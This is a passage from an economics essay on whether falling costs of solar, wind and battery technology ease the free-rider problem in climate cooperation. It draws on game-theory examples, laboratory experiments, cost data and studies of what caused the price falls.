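Governments can also free-ride on each other's purchases. Suppose two governments each want a wind farm that costs 100 and brings its owner private benefits worth 15 a year. If either buys this year, the price will drop to 80 next year and stay there. Both governments value money a year from now 5% less than money today.

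If the other government is going to buy, a government does better by waiting. Next year's price of 80 is worth about 76 today, so waiting saves about 24 and loses 15 in benefits, a net gain of about 9. If the other government also waits, the price stays at 100, and delaying the payment by a year saves only about 5 while losing the same 15 in benefits. So each government wants to buy only if the other won't.

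If the two governments can't agree on who goes first, each has to guess what the other will do. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each has about a 54% chance of buying in any year until one of them has bought, which leaves a 21% chance each year that neither does. With ten interested governments instead of two, the chance that nobody buys in a given year rises to about 42%, because each relies on the other nine.

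Differences in countries' preferences can break the deadlock. A government with a private benefit of 25 a year buys at once, because even a guaranteed price cut would save it only 24. Such differences can therefore produce a country that not only can afford the opening price but also has nothing to gain by waiting.

The speed of the price fall also affects whether governments wait. If the price fell by only 7% in a year, a government that waited would save about 11 but lose 15, so both governments would buy straight away. Governments have most reason to wait when the price is falling fast and the equipment brings its owner little benefit each year. Private benefits such as cleaner air therefore encourage a country to buy the equipment and to buy it early.

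### Sharing technology with outsiders

A spillover is a benefit that one actor's investment gives to others who did not pay for it. Catalytic cooperation depends on spillovers, but they also give a country a reason to stay out of any group that pays for the investment.

Both effects appear in a game where countries decide how far to switch to clean technology and face a catastrophe if they collectively do too little. When members share their innovations with outsiders, about 40% fewer countries join the agreement, but the outsiders later adopt the technology. Sharing is worthwhile if clean technology would bring only modest gains, because the members are then too few to prevent the catastrophe alone and need the outsiders' help. If it would bring large gains, enough countries join to do most of what is needed, and the outsiders do the rest. So low treaty membership doesn't necessarily mean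 cooperation is failing.

*Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) models a coalition that shares technology only among its members. Regions differ in what they gain from production and what they lose from warming, and they can join or leave at any time. Sharing technology raises the economic benefits members get from production, and members gain more in a larger coalition.

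Without enough technology sharing, coalitions in the model shrink as the world warms, because warming raises the gains from free riding faster than the value of cooperation. The risk of an abrupt, irreversible climate shock makes stable coalitions smaller still. After such a shock, they grow for a while and then shrink again. In the simulations, technology sharing produced larger coalitions and greater total benefits than sanctions on outsiders, although the two worked equally well in a simplified version of the model.

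This supports the case for a climate club more than it supports Hale's argument. In this model, technology attracts members because outsiders can't have it, whereas Hale wants prices to fall for everybody. The shared technology also raises the value of production in general, including production that causes emissions, so it isn't clean technology. The authors deliberately leave out growth in clean energy. The model shows that a private reward can hold together a coalition of dissimilar regions, but not how cheaper solar panels would affect cooperation.

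### The tipping experiment

The theorists assume that players understand the game and, in some models, that they find the better of two stable outcomes. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested this with 300 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in fixed, anonymous groups of five.

In each round, a player handed in either a red card, which contributed to the group, or a black card, which did not. Before play began, the group decided by majority vote whether to play a prisoner's dilemma or a tipping game, and everyone could see how the others had voted. The group played the chosen game for five rounds before voting again, for a total of four votes and 20 rounds. The tipping game had two versions, and each group could choose only one of them. The table gives a player's payoff for red and then for black, in tokens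 worth 10 cents each.

| Other players handing in red | Prisoner's dilemma | Easier tipping game | Harder tipping game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 0 / 5 |
| 1 | 4 / 7 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | 6 / 9 | 6 / 5 | 4 / 5 |
| 3 | 8 / 11 | 8 / 5 | 6 / 5 |
| 4 | 10 / 13 | 10 / 5 | 8 / 5 |

In the dilemma, black always pays 3 more than red. In the easier tipping game, red pays more once two others play it, and full cooperation pays 10, as in the dilemma. In the harder version, red pays more only once three others play it, and full cooperation pays 8. A group that chooses the harder version accepts a lower maximum payoff in return for a game in which cooperation can last.

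The experiment's tipping games differ from the dilemma because a player who hands in a black card gets nothing from the others' red cards. This is closer to a treaty with trade restrictions than to a falling price. Nothing gets cheaper in the experiment, and a country that refuses to buy solar panels still gets a better climate when others buy them. But the incentive is similar, because a falling price also makes contributing more attractive relative to staying out as more players contribute.

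When groups could choose the easier tipping game, 11 of the 20 did so at the first vote and the other nine switched to it at the second. With the harder version, all 20 groups began with the dilemma, and ten never switched. Groups that played the dilemma in this treatment handed in red 62% of the time in the first round and 5% of the time in the last. Whenever a group chose a tipping game, in either version, it reached full contributions by the end of that five-round phase.

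Groups that had cooperated better in the dilemma were more likely to stay with it. Their partial success encouraged them to keep trying for 10, and they ended up with less than the groups that had failed badly enough to switch to the tipping game. Barrett and Dannenberg concede that the groups that stayed might also have failed at the tipping game. But students who voted for the dilemma and lost the vote generally earned more than those who voted for it and won.

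Another 20 groups had to play both the dilemma and the harder tipping game before their first vote. Fifteen of them then chose the tipping game in at least one of two votes. The other five never chose it, even though they handed in red only 8% of the time on average in the dilemma. All five had failed to coordinate when they had to play the tipping game. A group that was disappointed with the dilemma would still not switch unless its players believed the tipping game would work.

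Barrett and Dannenberg see the same reluctance in the history of oil pollution at sea. Negotiators tried for more than fifty years to limit what tankers discharged before turning, in the 1970s, to a standard that keeps a tanker's oil separate from its ballast water. The new equipment was expensive, but ports could turn away ships without it, and owners wanted it once enough ports did so. Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used trade restrictions from the start. Members banned trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with non-members, so countries had more reason to join as membership grew. Restrictions on outsiders helped to create the tipping point in both treaties, so neither shows that cheap technology alone can create one.

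### Risk, inequality and trade in the laboratory

Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game in which players try to avert a shared disaster. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reviews this game and its many successors. Six players get €40 each and contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collects €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they may lose everything. No group reached the target when the risk of loss was 10%, one in ten did when it was 50%, and half did when it was 90%.

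The stakes explain much of this. A player who contributes a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player would keep an average of €36 at the 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Yet even at the 90% risk, half the groups failed.

Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues made some players richer than others, which bears on Hale's claim that differences between countries help. They set the risk at 50% and began with three rounds in which the computer chose the contributions. In some groups, it made half the players pay €4 a round and the other half nothing. Only 20% of these unequal groups reached the target, compared with 50% of the equal ones. When players could make non-binding announcements of what they intended to give, the success rates rose to 60% for unequal groups and 70% for equal ones. Richer players used the announcements to signal early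 that they would make up for the poorer ones.

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues varied wealth and risk together. When two rich players faced a higher risk of loss than four poor ones, 75% of groups succeeded, compared with only 13% when the poor players faced the higher risk. Differences between players therefore help when those most at risk can afford to act, but do serious harm when those players are poor. Small island states resemble the poor players who face the higher risk.

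Players could also use trade to enforce cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, let groups decide whether to make free trade conditional on contributing to a public good. In their model, this linkage produces either another prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game if outsiders can retaliate with tariffs. In one version of the experiment, a single player could impose linkage on the group. In another, linkage took effect only if enough players voted for it to reach the tipping point. Groups tried linkage more often when one player could impose it, but they coordinated more reliably and were better off overall when it needed wide support. This is some evidence for Barrett's participation threshold, although the players' reward came from trade and not from cheaper technology.

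### What students can show about states

A student in Magdeburg whose group cooperated fully in every round could earn €20, compared with €10 if nobody ever contributed. Governments have far more at stake, employ people to study the problem, and answer to voters and industries that want different things. They also deal with one another on trade, security and other issues. The percentages in these experiments therefore can't be used to predict how often states will cooperate.

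The experiments are more useful as a test of theorists' assumptions. If five players who share a printed payoff table can't find the better outcome, theorists need a reason to expect nearly 200 governments to find it. One possible reason is that governments can negotiate for years and write a participation threshold into a treaty. But unlike the students, governments have no payoff table. They don't know how far the price of a technology will fall, and their ministries may disagree about what cleaner air is worth.

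The fixed payoffs in these experiments also leave out the central feature of Hale's argument, because buying the technology in one round never made it cheaper in the next. The experiments provide evidence about trust, risk and the choice of rules, but they can't show whether people buy early or wait when they know that buying will lower the price. Testing that would require a price that falls with cumulative purchases and players who gain different amounts from the product.

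### When falling costs solve, ease or deepen the dilemma

Falling costs solve the dilemma if the price drops below what each important country gains from its own adoption. If the price drops that far only after many countries have adopted, countries also need either a way to start together, such as a participation threshold, or an early mover willing to take a loss.

A smaller fall in cost can also make cooperation easier. In the original ten-country dilemma, repeated play could sustain cooperation only if governments valued next year's gains at least 78% as much as this year's. If the cost fell from 8 to 3.5 and stayed there, a country would still do better in any single year by staying out. But cooperation would bring each country 6.5 a year, while a defector would gain 9 only once. Governments would then need to value next year's gains only 28% as much as this year's. Cheap technology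 and a treaty can therefore support each other, because a lower cost increases the reward for cooperating and reduces the temptation to cheat.

The dilemma worsens when countries expect others to pay for bringing down the price of clean technology, because they may delay the purchases that would lower it. The risk of delay is greatest if the technology spreads freely, the potential early movers are similar, and the equipment brings its owners little benefit in the meantime. An upcoming negotiation adds to the risk if governments that have already invested can expect tougher targets.

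## The price record of solar, wind and batteries

Whether falling costs solve the dilemma or only ease it depends on how far they fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that solar power costs about a hundredth of what it did in the 1980s, and onshore wind power about a tenth. Battery packs cost 92% less than in 2010. But the cost of onshore wind power has barely changed for four years, battery prices rose in 2026, and some other low-carbon technologies, including nuclear power, have often become more expensive.

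### Levelised cost and the figures since 2010

Analysts usually compare power plants by their levelised cost, the average price at which a plant has to sell its electricity to break even. They calculate it by dividing the plant's lifetime costs, including construction, financing, fuel and repairs, by the electricity it generates over its life, giving less weight to costs and output further in the future.

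Interest rates strongly affect the cost of solar and wind power, because almost all the money is spent at the start. A solar farm might cost $700 per kilowatt to build and generate 1,400 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt for 25 years. Leaving out running costs, its electricity would cost about $35 per megawatt-hour if investors want a 5% return and about $55 if they want 10%. The same panels therefore produce more expensive electricity in countries where borrowing is expensive.

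The most complete record comes from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). Its report *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) puts the average levelised cost of new solar farms at $44 per megawatt-hour, down from $408 in 2010. Onshore wind fell from $114 to $33 and offshore wind from $208 to $78. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 undercut the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. A turbine shortage had also roughly doubled the cost of building a new gas plant.

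Levelised cost doesn't reflect when the electricity arrives, so it makes solar power look cheaper than it is. At good sites, a solar farm with enough batteries and extra panels to deliver steady power 95% of the time costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour.

The table gives the construction cost of each technology because IRENA fits its learning rates to those costs. Installed capacity is a proxy for cumulative output, except for batteries.

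| Technology | Cost in 2010 | Latest cost | Cumulative output | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | $5,399 per kW | $667 (2025) | 40 GW in 2010, 2,392 GW in 2025 | 34% |
| Onshore wind farms | $2,381 per kW | $976 (2025) | 180 GW in 2010, 1,200 GW in 2025 | 25% |
| Offshore wind farms | $5,653 per kW | $2,931 (2025) | 3 GW in 2010, 91 GW in 2025 | About 13% |
| Lithium-ion battery packs | $1,474 per kWh | $117 (2026) | Over 1,000 GWh in 2024 alone | About 20% |

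The offshore rate is a rough estimate from only the first and last years. The battery prices come from the research firm BloombergNEF. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik estimated the battery learning rate in 2021 for cells sold between 1992 and 2016.

### Solar: from satellites to Chinese factories

The first buyers of solar cells had no good alternative. The American satellite Vanguard 1 carried them into orbit in 1958 because a battery alone would have run down within weeks. In the 1970s, oil companies and coastguards bought panels for offshore platforms and navigation buoys, which otherwise needed fresh batteries brought by boat. Panels cost more than $100 per watt in today's money in the mid-1970s, while the cheapest on the European market in early 2026 cost $0.07 per watt.

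Like country A in the ten-country example, these customers had a private benefit large enough to justify the opening price, but there were too few of them to support a large industry. Japan created the first mass market for rooftop solar. Its government had funded solar research since the oil crisis of 1973, and in 1994 it began to subsidise household systems, at first covering about half the cost. It reduced the subsidy as prices fell and ended it in 2005, when Japanese companies were making about half of the world's solar cells.

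Germany then bought on a far larger scale, using a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for each unit of electricity a producer feeds into the grid. Its first tariff, from 1991, paid 90% of the average retail price, which was enough for wind farms but far too little for solar. In 2000, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens replaced it (Hoppmann, Huenteler and Girod, 2014, *Compulsive policy-making*). Grid operators now had to buy solar power at 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, and electricity customers shared the extra cost through their bills. The tariff for new systems was to fall by 5% a year, but each owner kept the rate that applied when the system was installed.

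The coalition expected a mass market to make solar power cheaper, but it also wanted jobs, hoped to weaken the big utilities, and feared that Japan and the United States would win the race to build the industry. Such joint goods were a major reason the policy survived. By 2007 the industry employed about 40,000 people, and politicians of all parties were praising the law.

Parliament at first limited the scheme to 350 megawatts in total. It raised the limit in 2002 and abolished it at the end of 2003, when it also raised the tariff for rooftop systems to as much as 57.4 cents. Germany's solar capacity grew from 435 megawatts at the end of 2003 to nearly 25,000 at the end of 2011. In most years from 2005 to 2010, the country had about two-fifths of the world's solar capacity.

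The government had to keep cutting the tariff because its policy was working too fast. Officials had based the 5% annual reduction on comparable industries, but the cost of panels fell much faster, and manufacturers and system owners kept the difference as windfall profit. In 2009 the price of a complete system dropped by 29%, as Chinese panels arrived in bulk, silicon became cheaper, and the collapse of Spain's market left manufacturers with unsold panels. Investors rushed to buy because the tariff fell more slowly than system prices. If the tariff for new systems fell by 10% over the same period, a euro invested at the end of the year earned 27% more than one invested at the start.

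A 2009 reform tied the size of each tariff cut to the previous year's installations. Parliament added two extra cuts in 2010, of 10% and 3%, after representatives from the eastern states, where most of the panel factories were, blocked a larger one. It sped up the cuts again in 2011. By the start of 2012 the tariff was 40% of its 2004 level. Yet Germans had installed 7.5 gigawatts in 2011, more than twice the top of the government's target range.

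As installations grew, the extra cost of solar power to German electricity customers rose from €19 million in 2000 to €6.8 billion in 2011. In 2000 the environment ministry had expected support for all renewables to add about 0.1 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour within a few years, but by 2011 it added 3.53 cents. Because tariffs were guaranteed for 20 years, customers also kept paying for expensive early systems long after new ones had become cheap. Someone who installed panels in 2004 could collect that year's tariff until 2024.

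German demand also helped Chinese manufacturers enter the market. Panels were scarce after 2004, and Chinese firms sold them in Germany and spent the revenue on research and modern equipment, much of it from Western suppliers. Hoppmann and colleagues quote a policymaker who admitted that the German law had "played a decisive role" in the rise of China's solar industry. China introduced a national feed-in tariff in 2011 and was soon the largest buyer of panels as well as the largest producer. In 2025 it installed 315 of the 511 gigawatts added worldwide, and it has more than 90% of the world's panel manufacturing capacity.

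The latest steep fall in solar panel prices, of roughly two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, had a different cause from earlier ones. Dardour and colleagues attribute it mainly to a huge expansion of Chinese factories, which left manufacturers competing for too few customers. Some sold panels for less than they cost to make, which can't last. In April 2026 China also ended a tax refund on exported panels, which raised prices abroad.

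### Wind: Denmark's early market

Denmark depended heavily on imported oil when the price shot up in 1973. From 1979 its government paid 30% of the cost of a wind turbine if the national test station at Risø had approved the design. Many buyers were farmers and local cooperatives, who lived near their turbines and complained when the turbines broke. The manufacturers, several of which had started by making farm machinery, built small turbines and gradually made them larger. The government reduced the subsidy as turbines improved and ended it in 1989.

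Denmark was too small to support the wind industry alone. In the first half of the 1980s, generous tax credits set off a rush to build wind farms in California, and Danish companies supplied a large share of the turbines. When the credits expired, the market collapsed and several Danish manufacturers went bankrupt. Germany's 1991 tariff helped revive demand, and support schemes followed in Spain, the United States and, in the 2000s, China. China accounted for three-quarters of the onshore wind capacity added worldwide in 2025.

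Wind power became cheaper partly because construction costs fell and partly because turbines improved. Longer blades and taller towers catch more wind, so a new onshore wind farm in 2025 produced 36% of its theoretical maximum output over the year, compared with 27% in 2010. A learning curve fitted to the cost per kilowatt of capacity does not capture this improvement.

Costs also differ widely between countries. Onshore wind power cost $27 per megawatt-hour in China in 2025 and $52 in Germany. The world average was $33, but it rises to $51 without China, so a government elsewhere that relied on the world average would probably underestimate its own costs.

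Baumgärtner and Farmer separate the cost of the turbine from the other costs of a wind project. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs have not fallen at all. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, and the decline slows down. The paper forecasts that wind power will still cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while solar power will have fallen to about $8. (Its wind forecast is higher than IRENA's current average, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.)

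### Batteries: from camcorders to power grids

Batteries are the clearest case of a clean technology whose price first fell without any climate policy. Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1991, for video cameras, and makers of laptops and mobile phones soon became the main customers. These companies were willing to pay a high price per kilowatt-hour because a phone needs so little storage. At the 2010 average price of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour, a 10-watt-hour phone battery would cost about $15, but a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery would cost about $88,000.

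Tesla's first electric car, in 2008, ran on thousands of small cells of the kind used in laptops. As cars became the larger market for batteries, governments supported electric cars. Norway exempted them from its heavy taxes on new vehicles, California required manufacturers to sell some, and China subsidised both buyers and factories. At the 2026 average price of $104 per kilowatt-hour for electric-vehicle batteries, a 60-kilowatt-hour battery costs about $6,200.

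Power companies adopted large batteries after car factories had made them affordable. Dardour and colleagues put the cost of a complete grid battery that can run for four hours at $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, about 95% less than in 2010. About a quarter of the large solar farms that opened in 2025 had batteries. In *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), BloombergNEF attributed that year's 8% fall in average pack prices to excess factory capacity, fierce competition and a switch to cheaper materials.

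Average battery prices then rose by 5% to $117 in BloombergNEF's December 2026 survey, only the second increase since the series began in 2010, according to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*. Prices of packs for grid storage rose by 23% as demand from power companies and data centres rose sharply. Tariffs and more local production pushed the North American average to $145, compared with $88 in China. In Europe, where buyers had better access to Chinese batteries, prices fell by 4%.

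So extra demand can raise prices when factories are already at full capacity, and lowers them only after companies have built new ones. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's research on battery supply chains, expects prices to keep falling, but more slowly than before. She thinks changes in supply, demand and policy affect prices in the short term but rarely alter the trend over five or ten years.

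### What a fitted learning curve can and cannot show

A fitted curve does not separate learning from the effects of time, scale and research. It also does not show the direction of causation, since lower prices can lead to higher sales. Dardour and colleagues include both directions in their model, and estimate that a 1% fall in the cost of solar power raises annual installations by about 1.34%. If this were the only link between cost and installations, and costs fell steadily for reasons unrelated to production, annual installations would grow about 1.34 times as fast as costs fell. Cumulative output would eventually grow at the same rate. Plotting cost against cumulative output would then give a learning rate of about 40%, even though producing more had done nothing to lower costs. The actual estimate of 34% is therefore compatible with a lot of learning by doing or with very little.

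Estimated learning rates also depend on the region a researcher chooses. IRENA's rates for solar farms range from 15% in Brazil and 22% in China to 49% in Europe. Europe's rate is probably so high because it built much of its solar capacity early, so its later doublings came slowly while the panels it imported kept getting cheaper because of production elsewhere, rather than because its builders learn more than twice as fast as China's. A learning rate fitted to one region's capacity therefore includes savings that came from abroad.

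The fit also depends on the product staying the same. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the example of Ford's Model T, which followed Wright's law quite well until Ford replaced it with better cars that cost more. Buyers got more for their money, but a chart of the price per car would make it look as if learning had stopped.

Most of the published series record prices rather than production costs. When solar manufacturers sold at a loss, prices fell faster than their factories improved. Battery prices rose in 2026 when makers could charge more, although their manufacturing know-how had not declined.

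### How well the curves forecast

A curve can predict future prices well even if it explains little about what causes them to change. Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested this on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They fitted six formulas to the data available at various past dates and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law, which uses only time, was nearly as accurate.

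*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found a similar result. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the two usually erred by similar amounts in the same direction, so the forecasting record can't show which one describes the real cause.

Such forecasts are more useful with a range. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used data on 53 technologies to estimate how wide that range should be. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and costs do not return to the old path after a shock, so forecast errors build up over time. As an invented example, suppose a technology gets 10% cheaper in a typical year and independent yearly shocks move its cost by about 15% either way. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 35% of today's cost. Even if the forecaster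 knows the trend exactly, there is about a one-in-three chance that the actual cost will fall outside 22% to 56% of today's.

Energy modellers who did not rely on learning curves made much worse forecasts. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar power would get cheaper between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the actual fall was about 15% a year. The paper then used learning curves to argue that replacing fossil fuels quickly would cost less than doing it slowly, because early purchases make later ones cheaper. That conclusion assumes that buying more causes the price to fall, which an accurate forecast alone does not show.

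Prices since 2020 give the curves a mixed result:

- **Solar** has done slightly better than a curve would suggest. The world's capacity more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, so a learning rate of 20% would have cut the cost of building a solar farm by about a third. It fell by 38%, although the losses that manufacturers took on their panels account for some of that.
- **Onshore wind** power has cost $33 to $34 per megawatt-hour for four years, despite record construction. Wind farms themselves went on getting cheaper, by 8% in 2025 alone, but higher financing costs offset some of the savings.
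- **Battery packs** cost only about 3% less in 2026 than in 2024, after inflation, although battery production grew rapidly in between.

IRENA expects costs to fall more slowly from now on. It projects that the cost of building a solar farm will fall 39% between 2025 and 2030, but only another 14% in the following five years. It expects the cost of building onshore wind to fall about 19% over the whole decade.

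### Technologies that did not follow the curve

Nuclear power is the best-known exception. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that France's later reactors cost considerably more per kilowatt than its early ones, after inflation. This happened even though one state utility built more than 50 reactors to a few standard designs, which should have been ideal for learning. Later research using the utility's accounts found a smaller increase, but still no sustained fall. In the United States, the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Costs did fall in South Korea, which repeated similar designs on the same sites.

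Some renewable technologies have become more expensive. The levelised cost of hydropower rose by 41% between 2010 and 2025, and that of geothermal power by 53%. Developers tend to use the best sites first, and experience can't create more of them. New hydropower plants were 10% cheaper to build in 2025 than in 2024, but drier conditions and higher financing costs made their electricity 9% more expensive.

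Even for solar power, the parts of a project that do not come from a factory have been slow to get cheaper. Panels and inverters (which convert a panel's current for the grid) now make up only about 35% of the cost of a solar farm, on average, in the markets IRENA examined. The rest pays for frames, cables, labour, permits, grid connections and other items. In 2025 a solar farm cost $1,180 per kilowatt in the United States, compared with $533 in China. Panels and inverters cost at most $368 per kilowatt in any of the markets examined. Even if an American developer saved that much by getting them free, the rest of the project would cost more than a whole project in China. In Germany, the cost of a solar farm rose by 40% in 2025 while panel prices were falling.

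Offshore wind looked like a success until recently. Its levelised cost rose by 4% in 2024, according to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), and fell by 3% in 2025, but these averages cover projects that developers planned and financed years earlier. They are also heavily weighted towards China, which built 78% of the new capacity in 2025 at a levelised cost of $49 per megawatt-hour. Recent auctions elsewhere show the difficulties more clearly. No offshore developer bid in Britain's 2023 auction because the maximum price was too low. In January 2026 the British government awarded contracts for turbines fixed to the seabed at about $120 per megawatt-hour, well above the $78 average for projects that opened in 2025. Auctions have also failed in Denmark, Germany and France. Dardour and colleagues blame higher financing costs, shortages of installation ships and ports, and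 badly designed auctions. Developers have also moved into deeper water, where foundations cost more.

### What fast learners have in common

The technologies whose costs fell fastest are small products that factories make in enormous numbers. In 2025 the world added 511 gigawatts of solar capacity, equivalent to about a billion panels of 500 watts each, and 150 gigawatts of onshore wind, equivalent to about 25,000 turbines of 6 megawatts each. The nuclear industry has completed fewer than 1,000 power reactors in its history. A panel manufacturer can test a new process within a week, while a reactor builder may wait a decade to find out whether a change saved money.

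Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, add two characteristics that slow learning. One is complexity. In a reactor, for example, changing one part can force engineers to redesign many others. The other is the need to adapt a product to each site, as with dams, geothermal wells and the insulation of old houses. A solar panel has few parts and works much the same in Chile as in China. Wind turbines fall in between, since they are standard products but have thousands of parts and need foundations and roads suited to the site.

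Raw material prices also limit how far costs can fall. Much of the cost of electricity from coal is fuel, whose price fluctuates with the market and shows no lasting tendency to fall. Batteries partly share this problem, since lithium and other metals become a larger share of the cost as manufacturing gets cheaper. Manufacturers can partly avoid it by using different materials. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, which need no cobalt or nickel, made up about 94% of new grid storage in 2025.

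These differences affect which costs an early mover can lower for others. Cheaper panels can be sold wherever tariffs allow, but faster permitting in Bavaria does not directly help a developer in Brazil. Installation skills seem to spread too, but more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that when a country's non-equipment costs differ from the world average, the gap tends to close over about five to seven years. Differences in other costs last longer, and some, such as those due to the amount of sunshine, are beyond any government's control.

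## What caused the price falls and who gained from them

Germany and the other early buyers were catalysts only if their spending caused part of the fall in prices and countries that did not pay shared in the savings. A learning curve can't establish either, so economists have broken down the cost of a solar panel, compared cities that subsidised solar firms with cities that did not, and simulated the industry without subsidies. The results support both claims, but estimates of the early buyers' effect depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to check.

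### What made panels cheaper

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) gives an equation for the cost of a solar panel in terms of its efficiency, the silicon it uses, the size of the factory and other factors. The paper applies the equation to 1980, 2001 and 2012, when a panel cost $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars.

Credit is hard to divide because the effects of the changes multiply. Suppose a panel contains $100 of silicon, and both the price of silicon and the amount used fall by half. The silicon now costs $25, a saving of $75, but either change alone would have saved $50. The method splits the $75 in proportion to the logarithm of each change, so each is credited with $37.50.

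| What changed | 1980 | 2012 | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight converted to electricity | 8% | 15.2% | 23% |
| Cost of glass, frames, metal pastes and other materials | $9.17 per watt | $0.56 per watt | 21% |
| Price of silicon | $126 per kg | $26 per kg | 16% |
| Silicon used, as thickness including waste | 2.5 mm | 0.4 mm | 14% |
| Area of each wafer | 90 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% |
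| Yearly output of a typical factory | 1 MW | 1,000 MW | 11% |
| Output free of faults | 75% | 95% | 7% |

(Better efficiency also lowered the cost of other materials per watt, and the table counts that saving under efficiency. Other factory costs rose slightly, which offset about 4% of the fall.)

Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each improvement to a broader cause. They counted an improvement as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it was a small gain from routine production. By this count, research accounts for 59% of the fall, economies of scale for 22% and learning by doing for only 7%. Scale became more important after 2001, when the typical factory grew about 75-fold.

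Demand accounts for more than the 7%, because companies build big factories and pay for research when they expect to sell more panels. Kavlak and colleagues credit policies that expanded the market with all of the price fall from scale and learning and half of the fall from research, which together make up about 60% of the total. They chose half because companies and governments have spent similar amounts on clean-energy research. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, these policies would account for roughly a third.

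The weakest assumption is that all the scale, learning and private research resulted from policy. Some customers, such as the owners of offshore platforms, bought panels without a subsidy. The paper also estimates that up to 23% of the fall came from developments outside the solar industry, such as chipmakers' progress in producing silicon. The method divides the fall among its causes, but does not estimate what panels would have cost if Japan and Germany had never subsidised them.

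Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Jessika Trancik did similar accounting for lithium-ion batteries. They attributed more than half of the fall in cost between the late 1990s and the early 2010s to research, and about 30% to economies of scale. Most of that scale came from phones and laptops, not climate policy.

### What would have happened without subsidies

In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2022) used data from 2010 to 2015 to estimate a model of competition among 15 manufacturers, which together made about 70% of the world's conventional solar panels. In the model, each firm decides whether to pay for an efficiency improvement that lowers its production costs. One improvement costs an estimated $109 million or so, and a firm must expect large sales to justify it. Subsidies to buyers raise those expected sales.

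He then ran the model without the subsidies. If production costs had fallen just as fast, customers would have bought 51% fewer panels over the six years. If manufacturers had also responded to the smaller market by innovating less, customers would have bought 78% fewer, and the price would have fallen only about a third as much as it did.

The second result depends on a strong assumption. Efficiency is the only kind of innovation in the model, and in Gerarden's preferred estimates it explains between 3% and 32% of the fall in production costs. He assumes that subsidies reduced all other costs in the same proportion, and calls the result "somewhat speculative". Allowing for innovation more than doubles the estimated benefits of the subsidies with this assumption, but raises them by 4% without it. The model shows how demand can cause innovation, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

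Gerarden's simulations remove subsidies to buyers, but China also subsidised manufacturers. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) searched a database of Chinese regulations and found 78 solar subsidies that 43 of China's 358 cities had introduced by 2020. They compared each of these cities with a mix of cities that never subsidised solar, weighted to follow the same path as the subsidising city before the subsidies began.

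After a city introduced a subsidy, its solar firms filed about 64% more patents than the comparison suggested they would have without it, and the gap lasted at least 13 years. Their revenue, production capacity and exports rose too. Weighting patents by how often later patents cited them gave a similar result, so the firms were not simply filing worthless ones. The method can't rule out that other help that began at the same time, such as a cheap loan from a state bank, contributed to these gains.

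Subsidies for production and research had the largest effects. Subsidies for installing panels had effects too small to distinguish from zero, but that doesn't show that demand was unimportant. When a city pays residents to install panels, the panels may come from a factory in another city, so comparing cities misses much of the benefit. Germany's subsidies would also appear ineffective in this kind of comparison.

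To estimate the national effect, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model in which goods and knowledge move between cities and subsidised firms can take business from other firms. In this model, the city subsidies explain about half of the fall in solar prices in China and almost two-fifths of the fall in the global cost of panels. Installation subsidies still had only a small effect, although they cost much less than production subsidies.

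These shares can't be added to the 60% that Kavlak and colleagues credit to market policies, because the periods differ and because production and demand depended on each other. If a price fall required both German buyers and Chinese factory subsidies, removing either one in a simulation would eliminate the whole fall, so the whole fall would be attributed to each.

### How far the savings crossed borders

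Gerarden also removed only Germany's subsidies. He found that 86% of the extra panels bought because of German-induced innovation went to other countries. This figure should depend less on his bold assumption, because it measures where the extra panels went rather than how many there were.

In *The impact of technology-push and demand-pull policies on technical change*, Peters, Schneider and colleagues (2012) studied solar patents in 15 rich countries from 1978 to 2005. Policies that expanded the market led to more patents at home and abroad, and the researchers could not detect any advantage for the country that paid. They found no evidence that a government's support for research raised patenting in other countries.

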